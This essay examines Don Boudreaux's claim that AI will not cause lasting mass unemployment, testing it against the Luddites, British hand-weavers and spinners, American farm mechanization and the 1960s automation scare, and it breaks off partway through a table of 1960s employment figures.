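# Don Boudreaux on AI job fears and earlier panics over technological unemployment

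## Boudreaux and his argument from history

Donald J. Boudreaux is an American economist at George Mason University, where he once headed the economics department. He holds a chair for the study of free-market capitalism at the university's Mercatus Center. He writes on the blog Cafe Hayek, often as short letters to newspaper editors and to readers who have e-mailed him. He opposes tariffs and minimum wages, and he regularly writes about the fear that machines will leave people without work. He thinks this fear is as mistaken about artificial intelligence (AI) as it was about earlier inventions, and he made the case again in February 2026 in *Unfortunately, AI Won’t Cause Massive Unemployment*.

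Economists use the term technological unemployment for joblessness that arises because machines save labor faster than people find new uses for it. John Maynard Keynes popularized the term in 1930. His definition, which RealClearPolicy's *Does Artificial Intelligence Really Reduce Jobs?* (2022) quotes, doesn't require the gap between those two speeds to last, and he expected it to close. The economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, quote him blaming the "growing-pains of over-rapid changes". Boudreaux usually argues against a stronger idea, that the unemployment will be widespread and permanent.

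The worry is much older than Keynes. Mokyr and colleagues cite the English writer Thomas Mortimer, who in 1772 hoped never to see saw mills because they would shut thousands of people out of useful work. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, had defended machinery but announced in 1821 that he had changed his mind. He thought employers paid wages out of a limited fund of capital, so spending on machines could leave less for workers. But he considered this a rather special case and expected higher productivity to eventually raise the demand for labor.

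Many versions of the fear of technological unemployment rest on what economists call the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any job done by a machine is lost for good. In an April 2017 letter, Boudreaux blamed this belief (without using the name) for much of the hostility to robots, trade and immigration, and wrote that the number of tasks people can gainfully do for each other is "practically unlimited". A person can agree with that and still worry that machines might do the new tasks too, so his case depends a good deal on how earlier inventions turned out.

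### The steps of the argument

Most of Boudreaux's letters use only a part of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Labor-saving technology, meaning any tool or method that lets people produce the same output with less work, is as old as humanity.
2. Each such technology did away with some jobs.
3. None of them caused lasting unemployment.
4. Robots and AI are further labor-saving technologies.
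5. So people should not expect lasting unemployment from robots and AI.

The argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if its premises are true. Its strength depends on how many separate cases there are and how closely the new case resembles them.

Boudreaux also offers a reason the pattern should hold. In a July 2017 letter to the Washington Post, Boudreaux (2017) answered the columnist Robert Samuelson, who had written that fear of robots would be justified if firms never spent the money that robots saved them. Boudreaux replied that growth would continue even if firms burned the extra profits. In his view, the benefit comes from the workers and materials that a labor-saving method frees. Entrepreneurs use them for activities that were previously too expensive, as happened when farming came to need fewer workers.

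He attached a condition, that the price system "continues to operate with reasonable freedom". This matters because if firms really burned their profits, total spending would fall, and the idle workers would find jobs only if wages and prices fell to match. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, agrees with Boudreaux that productivity growth has not historically gone along with higher unemployment. But it sets a different condition, expecting growth elsewhere to make up for lost jobs as long as the country maintains aggregate demand, the total spending in the economy.

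Deirdre McCloskey, an economic historian whom Boudreaux often cites, argued in Reason's *The Myth of Technological Unemployment* (2017) that if machines caused lasting unemployment, it would have happened already, "repeatedly and massively". The United States then had about 160 million civilian jobs and lost 1.7 million of them every month. Had those losses been permanent, a third of the labor force would have been out of work within a few years. Video stores employed well over 100,000 people in 2000, and their clerks did not end up permanently unemployed. The journalist Henry Hazlitt had made a similar argument in *The Curse of Machinery* (1964), an essay from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group. He wrote that anyone who consistently believes machines cause unemployment must blame every technical improvement for it.

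Boudreaux has used almost the same monthly figure against critics of trade. An article by another author at the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, quotes him on it. The critics had estimated that imports destroyed 3.72 million American jobs from 2001 through 2007. Employers made 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in September 2017 alone, so the total for two ordinary months comes close to the critics' estimate for the whole period.

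The comparison shows how much job loss an economy absorbs in normal times, but it is weaker evidence about technology. Layoffs and discharges have many causes, and they include people whom an employer fired and then replaced, so McCloskey goes too far in treating all 1.7 million positions as gone. People who lose jobs in normal times also look for new ones when most occupations are still hiring. The comparison does not show whether they would do as well if one technology cut demand in many occupations at once.

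### One historical example or many

In April 2015 the New York Times published "The Machines Are Coming", an article by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) reprints long extracts. Tufekci described software that could process speech, recognize faces and read their expressions, and argued that such machines shift power toward employers even where they do not replace anyone. Her example was a call-center worker in the Philippines who expected to lose his job because a code from his supervisor had failed to work. She wrote that optimists cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, and replied that "one historical example is no guarantee of future events".

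Boudreaux (2015) replied in a letter to the newspaper that the Industrial Revolution was far from the only example. Following McCloskey, he wrote that labor-saving inventions had appeared throughout human history, though they came faster after the Industrial Revolution. His earlier examples included the wheel, the bucket, the knife, fishing nets, printing with moveable type, and domesticated oxen and horses. Later ones included electricity, the internal-combustion engine, the assembly line, chemical fertilizers and pesticides, refrigeration and information technology. He wrote that none of these had caused "permanent and widespread increases in involuntary human idleness". He added that every such advance in a market economy since the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, including those of recent decades, had been followed by better living standards for the masses.

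Boudreaux is plainly right about the number of examples, but it is less clear how much the additional ones strengthen his argument. Nobody measured unemployment when people began to use buckets. Most people in early societies worked for their own households or under obligation to a lord, so they could hardly have suffered "involuntary idleness" in the modern sense. The cases most relevant to a modern labor market come from roughly the last two centuries, the period Tufekci had in mind.

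A longer list would not give Tufekci a guarantee either, and Boudreaux does not quite say that it would. His letter also does not address her complaint about employers' power. A worker can keep a job and still have less say in it, and Tufekci wrote in the same article that the problem was "not us versus the machines".

### Vanished jobs and very old robots

Boudreaux returned to the subject that July, after a colleague sent him photographs of people doing jobs that technology had since eliminated. In *Unfortunately, the Job of the Good Economist Will Never be Destroyed*, on Cafe Hayek, he wrote that of these workers he remembered only the milkman, and barely. Milkmen were disappearing in the 1960s, as refrigerators became common even in working-class homes like the one he grew up in. Families who could keep milk cold needed fewer deliveries, so the job declined without any machine taking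 over the delivery itself.

In the post, Boudreaux credited McCloskey with the idea that technology includes much more than modern devices, and he gave further examples: hoes, bridles, shepherding dogs, bricks, dirt roads, candles, salting and pickling. He wrote that each of these destroyed some jobs that people would otherwise have done. He acknowledged that innovation has sped up in the past few centuries and perhaps again in the past few decades. But he thought people's demand for a better life had not weakened, and he saw the real danger in governments that would use their power to suppress or divert human creativity.

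In a passage that Boudreaux posted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day…* (2014), McCloskey calls a spinning jenny, a Stone Age hand ax and a chariot wheel all "robots", since each reduces labor. McCloskey notes that the ordinary Afrikaans word for a traffic light is "robot", and a traffic light does replace a policeman in white gloves. Boudreaux extended the argument to trade, writing that anyone who objects to imports or immigrants as substitutes for domestic labor has to explain how these differ from city buses and washing machines. He developed the point in FEE's *Why All Protectionists Are Essentially Luddites* (2017), whose title refers to the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. He sees no economic difference between saving his own labor with a bread machine and saving it by buying bread from a baker.

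Boudreaux defended his warning about government more fully in *What's Ultimately Being Controlled Are People's Choices* (2015), a letter to a reader, a home-schooling mother in Colorado, who wanted voters to control technology to spare people the pain of losing their jobs. He objected that interest groups would capture the controls and use them to protect their own privileges. He also argued that technology by itself destroys no jobs, and that cab drivers were losing work to Uber only because passengers chose to ride with it and other drivers chose to work for it. This is a fair account of who makes the decisions, but it is less helpful to the cab drivers who lose work because of other people's choices.

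Boudreaux argued for the benefits of letting jobs disappear in a column for AIER, which he excerpted in Cafe Hayek's *On Jobs and Economic Dynamism* (2023). He wrote that a farmer whose prospects were failing decades ago could not have known that some of his grandchildren would work for Apple, FedEx or Ikea, or design websites in a loft in SoHo. Those jobs exist because the people who now do them were no longer needed in older occupations. Boudreaux also argued that a government that froze all jobs in place would not even preserve the present standard of living. Supplies of materials run low, tastes change and populations age, and entrepreneurs are needed to adjust to these changes. The state cannot keep entrepreneurs inactive and still rely on them to make such adjustments when needed.

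Mokyr and colleagues support the point about the grandchildren, writing that nineteenth-century economists essentially missed how new products create whole new sectors. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who forecasts mass joblessness because no new occupations are in sight. But it does not guarantee that new occupations will appear, or that people rather than machines will fill them.

Boudreaux also used the example of central heating. In FEE's *Think of All the Jobs Central Heating Destroyed* (2017), he cited the historian Stanley Lebergott's point that families without it had to cut and haul fifteen to twenty tons of wood. As late as 1919, half of all farm women carried in their own firewood. Central heating, running water and household appliances freed women to take paid jobs, and no permanent rise in unemployment followed. The example shows that an economy can absorb many more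 workers. But most of the labor saved was unpaid, so it doesn't show what happens to people whose wages depended on the work that a machine took over.

### Whether a bucket and a computer belong in one class

Boudreaux defends grouping robots with older tools in *Robots Are Nothing New* (2015). He writes that today's robots are more advanced than a bucket, but that the metal plough was also more advanced than the wooden one. For him, the important similarity is that all these devices allow the same output with fewer workers. That is a sound definition of labor-saving technology, but his argument from history also requires the new device to resemble the old ones in whatever allowed displaced people to find other work.

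In *What would “peak human” look like?*, the Berkeley economist Brad DeLong (2015) argues that it may not. Earlier machines replaced human muscle and then human fingers, but each of them, from the potter's wheel to the jet engine, needed a human brain to guide it, so each new machine made brains more useful. Computers are the first machines to compete with the brain.

DeLong's test case is the horse, which Boudreaux's own list from April 2015 includes as a tool. Economists usually reason that machines lower prices, leaving people with more money to spend, and that this spending creates work for those who lost jobs. DeLong observes that one could have said the same in defense of horses a century ago. Yet the number of horses in the United States peaked, by his recollection, in the 1910s and then fell sharply because an additional horse was no longer worth its feed.

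Unlike horses, people can learn a new trade, move to another city or start a business. But those abilities help only while some work still pays enough to live on, and the dispute is over whether such work will remain. In *My Response to Luddism* (2015), Boudreaux answers that unmet human wants always leave work to do. This claim is based on scarcity rather than on the record of past inventions.

The historians give some support to DeLong's side, although they think long-term technological unemployment is unlikely. Mokyr and colleagues explain that the Luddites' fears did not come true mainly because early machines could replace only a limited number of human activities, while raising the demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. If that explanation is right, the historical record is a guide to AI only as far as AI has similar limits. Law & Liberty's *Is There a Technology Trap?*,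 a review of a book by the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, contrasts nineteenth-century machines, which needed average people to run them, with new ones, which need a few highly skilled people.

The blogger Kevin Drum complained about the same inference in *Yes, the Luddites Were Wrong. But So Was Thomas Malthus* (Mother Jones, 2013). Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people poor. His theory fitted most of earlier history fairly well but began to fail in Britain at about the time he published it, which makes him an awkward precedent for anyone who reasons from a long record.

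### What would count against the claim

The words "permanent", "widespread" and "involuntary" make Boudreaux's claim much easier to defend. "Permanent" excludes hardship that eventually ends, even if it lasts for the rest of someone's working life, as it did for some hand-weavers. "Widespread" excludes the ruin of a single trade or town. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from a think tank that favors new technology, reports that about 66 percent of American workers who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again when the government surveyed them. This supports its point that most displaced workers find new jobs. The other third were still looking for work or had left the labor force, but they don't count against Boudreaux's claim unless their number keeps growing.

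The claim also does not cover pay or the quality of work. The economist Robert Shiller, in *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradation Then and Now*, finds that over much of the last two centuries people worried about inequality, monotony and the loss of independence at work, as well as about jobs. Boudreaux's separate statement about living standards does cover pay, but he sets no limit on how long the improvement may take.

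A fair test would look for a rise in joblessness that lasted through several business cycles, reached many occupations and regions, and affected people who wanted to work. Output per worker would also have to be rising, since otherwise machines would be an unlikely cause. Even then, the two conditions on the claim would leave room for argument. Boudreaux concedes that labor markets have natural and man-made frictions, and says the remedy for the man-made ones is to remove them. He could blame lasting unemployment on regulation, and the Economic Policy Institute could blame it on weak demand.

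Economists had this argument in the 1930s. As Mokyr and colleagues recount, the labor economist Ewan Clague wrote in 1935 that industry was displacing workers faster than it could reabsorb them. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, answered in 1939 that machines had little to do with unemployment and that the price system had failed to permit new jobs. The Depression does not refute Boudreaux, because mass unemployment ended within a few years, though someone living through its tenth year could not have known it would.

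The modern figures that most challenge Boudreaux's argument concern American men of prime working age. *Today's Employment Data Come from a System Designed to Measure the Great Depression* reports that the share without paid work has risen since the mid-1960s, and that the share with work was slightly lower in February 2023 than in March 1940. The change is widespread, but the trend by itself does not show that technology caused it. Many of the men without work are not looking for a job, so the official unemployment rate excludes them, and a defender of Boudreaux could call their idleness voluntary. A critic could answer that men stop looking when the jobs open to them are no longer worth having.

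## Hand-weavers and farm workers

Boudreaux's February 2026 letter to the Wall Street Journal has one sentence of history, which traces predictions of mass unemployment back at least to the British hand-weavers, "led by the fictional Ned Ludd", who warned that power looms would ruin ordinary workers. Hand-weavers made cloth at home on looms they worked themselves, and manufacturers paid them by the piece. Power looms ran on steam in factories. The example supports Boudreaux's argument only if the weavers predicted lasting joblessness and were wrong.

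### Who the Luddites were

Most Luddites were not weavers. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, describes them as skilled workers from several textile trades who wrecked machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1817. Stocking knitters, who already worked on knitting machines, carried out the first attack under Ludd's name on 11 March 1811 in Arnold, a village near Nottingham. They objected to wide frames, which made cheap fabric that employers cut and sewed into poor-quality stockings, and to employers who hired people without the legally required seven-year apprenticeship.

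In Yorkshire, the most active Luddites were the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. They attacked shearing frames, which required less skill to do the same job. Boudreaux's description fits only the cotton district around Manchester, where crowds attacked factories that used steam-powered looms, often during food riots. Even there, the looms were mostly a future threat, since Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and more than 200,000 hand-loom weavers.

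Binfield thinks machines were not the main threat to these workers. War with France had closed export markets, and bad harvests had made food expensive. A Nottingham magistrate gave a similar explanation in a February 1812 letter, which The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces. He wrote that in many places a fifth of the frame workers had been out of work before the trouble began. Some hosiers, the merchants who dealt in stockings, took advantage of this to pay less, and the frame-breakers mainly targeted them. But a reward notice from January 1812 concerns five broken frames whose operators had all been earning the full price.

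Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the Luddites did not hate technology but objected to a few owners using it to take control of their livelihoods. That fits Nottingham better than Yorkshire. As Mokyr and colleagues describe the riots, the Nottingham men cared more about low wages and working practices than about mechanization, and in Lancashire machines were a convenient target in a dispute with employers. But the Yorkshire croppers clearly wanted to slow mechanization. To the extent that Brookings is right, Boudreaux is answering a prediction that many Luddites did not make, and evidence that jobs remained plentiful would not have settled their dispute over pay and control.

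Boudreaux's side of the argument is just as old. In March 1812 a writer signing himself "An Old Weaver" printed a handbill in Manchester, which the National Archives also reproduces. He told spinners and weavers that four times as many of them had work as before the machines. He argued that cheaper weaving would create more work for spinners by increasing the demand for thread. He compared the rioters to ferrymen who had rioted over a new bridge across the Thames, and asked what right the few who lost had to complain when everyone else gained. He also thought it was good that little children could now earn their own living.

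### What happened to the hand-weavers

The Old Weaver had recent experience on his side. Spinning machines had made yarn cheap from the 1770s on, and somebody had to weave it. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people took it up, including former spinners. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, reproduce estimates of how many people worked in the British cotton industry:

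| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Cotton factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | 60,000 |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | 277,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

These totals fit Boudreaux's argument. The industry had far more jobs in 1862 than in 1788, and hand-weaving kept growing for years after the Luddite riots. But the factories preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control, so many of the new jobs did not go to the men who had lost the old ones.

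Hand-loom weavers' pay fell long before their numbers did. They earned about 240 pence (one pound) a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Factory workers' weekly pay stayed at about 120 pence from 1806 to 1820. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson note that witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

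The power loom's role in this is less clear than is usually assumed. By 1820 weavers had lost more than half of their pay, yet factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving. The number of hand-weavers had grown by almost a third since 1806, and that competition for work would have lowered pay even without machines. The power loom mattered more later, when Britain had at least 100,000 of them by 1833 and hand-weavers' pay had no chance to recover.

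Historians have disagreed about why so many people stayed in a trade that paid so badly. David Landes attributed it to the obstinacy of men who would not give up their independence for factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that as part of the answer, but they find that Lancashire had few other jobs. Cotton factories did not expand fast enough to take in many weavers until the 1820s, and no other industry was booming. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* contrasts this with the previous generation, when many home spinners who lost their work could switch to weaving.

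Boudreaux's broader claim, that ordinary people's living standards rose after each such advance, depends on British real wages, meaning pay adjusted for prices. Economic historians agree that real wages stagnated until 1815. For the period from 1815 to 1851, Gregory Clark estimates a rise of 51 percent, Robert Allen 25 percent and Charles Feinstein 21 percent. They largely agree on wages before adjustment but disagree about prices, above all the price of bread. Clark calculates it from the price of wheat, while Allen prefers the recorded prices of a standard loaf. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, and think real wages did not clearly depart from their earlier trend until well into the 1830s.

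They also report that Britain had no mass unemployment in these decades, as workers leaving agriculture found work in growing industries. This supports Boudreaux on jobs. He is also right about living standards over a long enough period. Krugman (2025) writes in *Technology and Jobs* that Ricardo's 1821 warning about machinery was clearly too pessimistic in the very long run but may have been right about the early nineteenth century.

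### The hand-spinners

The women who spun yarn at home before mechanization are a harder case for Boudreaux. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that spinning wool, cotton and flax employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. Almost all of them were women, who fitted the work around farm labor and other jobs. Within a few decades, machines did nearly all the spinning.

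No national unemployment statistics exist for the period, so Schneider compares written reports on whether women could find work. Around 1770 the traveler Arthur Young found that work for women was widely available, and he found spinning in more than half of the places he gave information on. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief surveyed the parishes. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34 percent reported little or irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Schneider also compares the places that appear in both sources. By 1834 spinning had disappeared from all of them, and half had only little or irregular work for women, compared with one place around 1770.

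This evidence is not enough to calculate an unemployment rate, and other changes in the countryside over sixty years may explain part of the shortage. Still, a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, reaches the same conclusion by a different route, writing that factory spinning created large-scale technological unemployment for the first time. Mokyr and colleagues hold that the Industrial Revolution did not cause technological unemployment on a large scale, so specialists still disagree.

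The apparent effect of spinning machines on jobs also depends on which workers one counts. A 2026 Hoover Institution essay repeats a favorite example of Henry Hazlitt's, that England had 7,900 people making cotton textiles when Richard Arkwright invented his spinning machinery and 320,000 twenty-seven years later. The second figure is nearly double the estimate for 1788 that Acemoglu and Johnson use. More importantly, the comparison covers only cotton, which was a tiny industry before the machines. It leaves out the far larger number of women who spun wool and flax, and whose work the machines later took over.

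Schneider's case comes closer than the weavers' to what Boudreaux says has never happened. The unemployment was widespread and apparently involuntary, and it lasted into at least the 1830s. Schneider considers the case unusual because few technologies have replaced such a common job or raised productivity more than a hundredfold in seventy years.

### American farming

Farming is Boudreaux's better example. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) reports that agriculture employed 41 percent of the American workforce in 1900, 21.5 percent in 1930, 16 percent in 1945, 4 percent in 1970 and 1.9 percent in 2000. A US Department of Agriculture count that includes part-time jobs, reprinted in Agri Marketing's *USDA Agriculture and Related Industries Provide 10.3% of Employment*, puts the share at 1.4 percent in 2020.

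USDA Economic Research Service (2022) found that hours of farm labor fell by 83 percent between 1948 and 2017 while output nearly tripled. Tractors accounted for much of this change, along with chemical fertilizers, pesticides and better breeds of plants and animals. Farmers owned 920,000 tractors in 1930 and 4.7 million in 1960, and by then most of their horses and mules were gone.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000* gives an idea of where the jobs went:

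| Occupation | Share of workers, 1910 | Share of workers, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers and farm laborers | 33.0% | 1.2% |
| Private household servants | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Factory operatives and similar | 15.7% | 10.4% |
| Clerical workers | 5.2% | 17.4% |
| Managers, officials and proprietors | 6.5% | 14.2% |
| Other service workers | 3.5% | 13.0% |
| Professional and technical workers | 4.4% | 23.3% |

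Many people who left farms went into factories, as the Hoover essay points out, but by 2000 operatives made up a smaller share of workers than in 1910. Most of the growth was in offices, professions and services. These figures don't trace individuals, and few middle-aged farmhands probably became engineers. The change took a century, and before 1945 farming's share of the workforce fell by an average of little more than half a percentage point a year. Much of that decline could have happened as older farmers retired and their children chose other work.

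### How released workers find new jobs

In his July 2017 letter, Boudreaux gave farming as an example of how machines free workers for new industries. Suppose a farm employs ten people, and a tractor lets six of them grow the same crop. The other four can now work for businesses that could not have hired enough people at a profitable wage while the farm needed them. Entrepreneurs looking for such opportunities hire them, and the country has the old crop plus whatever the four produce.

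The farm example also shows why Boudreaux thinks firms could burn their extra profits without causing unemployment. Suppose the farmer saves four wages a year and burns the money. The banknotes are gone, but the crop and the four workers remain. Less money is now available to buy the same goods, so prices tend to fall and everyone else's money buys a little more. In effect, the farmer has given the savings to everyone else who holds money, and their extra purchases can keep the four workers busy. Boudreaux does not spell out these last steps in his short letter, but his conclusion needs something like them.

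The argument is weakest where it relies on falling prices, so Boudreaux's condition that the price system be reasonably free matters here. Wages are prices too, and they rarely fall quickly. Employers hesitate to cut them, contracts fix them for a time, and people with debts still owe the same number of dollars.

American farming is only a rough test of the proviso, because farm prices were not set freely for much of the period. According to Dimitri and colleagues, the federal government began supporting farm prices and limiting supply in 1933, and continued in various forms for decades. Workers left farming anyway. Either the mechanism can work despite a lot of interference, or "reasonable freedom" is too vague to rule out many outcomes.

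The 1930s were also the one time when the movement of workers into new jobs plainly stalled. Farm families were poor even by the standards of the Depression and had few jobs to go to outside farming. Ewan Clague's gloomy 1935 forecast was based partly on tractors, which were helping to drive people off the land and into cities that had no work for them.

The hand-weavers come closer to a test in which wages were free to adjust. In 1808 Parliament rejected a bill that would have guaranteed them a minimum wage, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. Their pay fell and, as Boudreaux's mechanism predicts, mass unemployment did not follow. But the weavers kept their work by accepting less and less for it, and Allen describes their eventual earnings as bare subsistence. Boudreaux promises in the letter that released workers will find other uses for their labor, but not that those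 uses will pay as well, and a generation of weavers earned less.

### Whether high wages bring the machines

Boudreaux credits another argument to the economist George Selgin. Cafe Hayek's *The Economic Logic of Robots* (2016) reprints an e-mail in which Selgin complained that many economists write as if technology had "a mind of its own". He argued that people develop labor-saving tools when labor is scarce and expensive, so the tools cannot keep spreading until labor is superabundant unless something else keeps wages too high. Selgin thought minimum-wage laws and similar interference caused both the unemployment and the machines that people blame for it.

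Boudreaux agreed, and added that inventors' time and materials are scarce as well, so nobody builds a robot for one job without a reason to choose it over another. When a robot replaces workers, he wrote, observers are usually seeing the third or fourth stage of a process that began with a shortage of those workers. He repeated the idea in December 2019 in *I’m Still Not the Least Worried About AI Causing Lasting Unemployment*, an e-mail to an economics student, where he called the adoption of robots a result of labor's growing scarcity, not a cause of its superabundance.

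The power loom supports the first half of that statement surprisingly well. Allen calculated whether early looms would have paid for themselves. William Horrocks's loom of 1803 passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand-weaver managed 65. The loom could still compete because factories ran it for longer hours, because women worked it for less than hand-weavers earned, and because a new machine for preparing the yarn let one weaver mind two looms.

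Above all, hand-weavers were expensive. Allen finds that at the wages they earned between 1800 and 1814, a power loom needed a speed of about 38 to return 15 percent a year, close to what Horrocks had achieved. If weavers had earned only as much as building laborers, the loom would have needed a speed of about 64. Allen estimates that no loom reached that speed until 1822, and inventors might have given up before then.

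Allen also found something close to a natural experiment in Ulster, where weavers made linen. Power looms could weave linen too with small changes, but in the 1840s Irish manufacturers still used hand-weavers because their wages were so low. The Famine then killed many people and drove others abroad. Wages rose in the 1850s, and the manufacturers began to install power looms.

The evidence is weaker for spinning. Allen argues that high wages also encouraged the invention of spinning machines, but Humphries and Schneider studied the earnings of hand-spinners in *Spinning the industrial revolution* (2019) and found no high-wage economy in hand-spinning. If they are right, one of the leading inventions of the Industrial Revolution did not depend on expensive labor.

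The history of tractors partly supports Selgin. *Daron Acemoglu*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, quotes the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, who asked why American farmers took from 1910 to 1960 to switch from horses to tractors. They found that horses, which needed more labor, became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose. Their other reason was that tractors kept getting better, and a machine that improves enough will pay even where wages have not risen.

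Allen's model has the same feature. Once Horrocks's loom was in use, manufacturers and inventors kept improving it, and by 1860 looms ran at about 200. At some point along the way, they became worth buying even when wages were low, so low wages no longer protected anyone's job. Hand-weavers' wages were low by then, partly because of the power loom. Boudreaux treats scarcity as the cause and robots as the result, but in weaving, scarcity led to the power loom, which then made weavers abundant.

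The hand-spinners are a further problem for Selgin, because no minimum-wage law kept their pay up. For the parishes of 1834, the disappearance of spinning is a simpler explanation than some other obstacle to lower wages. A defender of Selgin who proposed such an obstacle, perhaps the system of poor relief, would have to show that it kept wages up.

### Who bore the losses

American farm families could adjust by earning income off the farm, an option the weavers mostly lacked. About 30 percent of farmers worked off the farm for part of the year in 1930. By 1970 more than half of farm households had income from elsewhere, and by 2002 nearly all did. That year the average farm household earned almost $8,000 more than the average American household. That average covers only families who still had a farm, and the number of farms had fallen by 63 percent since 1900.

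Boudreaux's examples hold up on one point, which is that neither the power loom nor the tractor left a country with permanent mass unemployment. Mokyr and colleagues call the decline of hand-weaving "by and large a one-generation affair", and note that the weavers' children could become engineers or telegraph operators. For the weavers, though, one generation was most of a working life. A man who was twenty in 1806 was forty-four in 1830, when a week at the loom paid less than a third of what it had when he was young. By the middle of the century, when he would have been in his sixties, building laborers earned three or four times as much as the remaining hand-weavers.

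## The automation scare of the 1960s

Boudreaux's writings on robots and AI don't appear to cite the automation warnings of the 1960s. These suit his argument better than the Luddites do, because prominent people predicted a permanent jobless class and official statistics show what happened next. Boudreaux came closest to citing them in an August 2016 letter, where he quoted McCloskey's remark that the "repeated alarms against robots are silly" without naming any of the alarms.

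Other people who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment have made the comparison. In a Washington Times (2026) op-ed, Thomas Beck, a former federal labor official, cited a 1964 warning to President Lyndon Johnson as a failed prediction. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, described the present as another time of low unemployment and rising fear of automation. That description fits the later 1960s, but unemployment was high when the scare began.

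### Why automation seemed to be the cause

Each recovery seemed to leave more people without work than the one before, which helps explain the alarm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* lists average unemployment rates of 2.9 percent for 1953 and 4.1 percent for 1956. After the recession of 1958, the annual rate stayed at or above 5.5 percent until 1964.

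In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention* (1960), Kennedy, then running for president, told union delegates that automation was already threatening thousands of jobs and whole plants. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) recounts that another recession had pushed unemployment to 7.1 percent by May 1961. That month, in the speech where he proposed sending a man to the Moon, Kennedy asked Congress for money to retrain several hundred thousand workers.

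Two camps formed, which The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) calls expansionists and structuralists. Expansionists thought people were out of work because total spending was too low, and structuralists blamed automation. If the government raised spending, an expansionist would expect employers to hire the unemployed, while a strict structuralist would expect many of them to remain jobless because they lacked the skills employers wanted.

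### The Triple Revolution memo

The clearest statement of the fear came from the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), which sent a memo to President Johnson on March 22. More than thirty people signed it, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner, the civil-rights organizer Bayard Rustin, the publisher of Scientific American and the Detroit auto worker James Boggs. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal signed but noted that he was only "in broad agreement." A White House aide sent a polite reply two weeks later. According to Modern Age, more than five hundred newspapers and magazines discussed the memo in the following year.

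Two of the three revolutions were nuclear weapons, which the committee thought had made war unwinnable, and the worldwide demand for human rights. The memo is mainly about the other, cybernation, in which computers joined to self-regulating machines run production. The committee believed such a system could produce almost without limit while needing less and less human labor.

It argued that machines were gaining abilities faster than many people could. Those people would lose their jobs, fail to find others, and have little to spend. Firms would then produce less, so other workers would lose their jobs too. The country could make enough for everyone, but most people could claim a share only by holding a job. The result would be "a permanent impoverished and jobless class."

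The committee thought the people with the most unmet wants had no money. This argument does not depend on the lump-of-labor fallacy, and Boudreaux's point that human wants are never satisfied does not answer it. He also needs a reason to expect that people replaced by machines will still have something to sell.

### The committee's figures

The committee reported that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than in earlier years, and expected growth to speed up further. But a recession had ended in 1961, and output per hour usually jumps in a recovery because firms put idle workers and machines back to work. In response to the committee, a 1965 essay in The New York Review of Books argued that productivity growth had probably not accelerated.

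The committee was right that official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent in the 1960s. It added that the rate was about 15 percent for teenagers and 30 percent for Black teenagers, and that the official count left out people who had given up looking. It estimated that more than eight million people wanted jobs and had none, twice the official figure.

Its most striking claim was that private industry had almost stopped creating jobs. Of 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962, it credited only about 200,000 to private industry "through its own efforts". *Automation and the State*, a Commentary essay by one of the signers, gives a breakdown that probably explains the number. Direct government employment accounted for 46 percent of the growth, government purchases for 19 percent, nonprofit institutions for 16 percent and part-time jobs from private demand for 14 percent. That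 leaves 5 percent, or about 215,000, for full-time jobs from private demand.

The committee's figure left out every part-time job and every private-company job that depended on a government order. It also covered a period that began near the top of a boom and included two recessions. It was therefore a poor basis for the prediction that the private sector would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if cybernation spread through services as many expected.

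### What happened to employment

The table combines those unemployment rates with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date*. The labor-force participation rate is the share of the adult population that has a job or is looking for one.

| Year | Unemployment rate | People with civilian jobs | Labor-force participation rate |
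|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 4.3% | 64.1 million | 59.6% |
| 1961 | 6.7% | 65.7 million | 59.3% |
| 1964 | 5.2% | 69.3 million | 58.7% |
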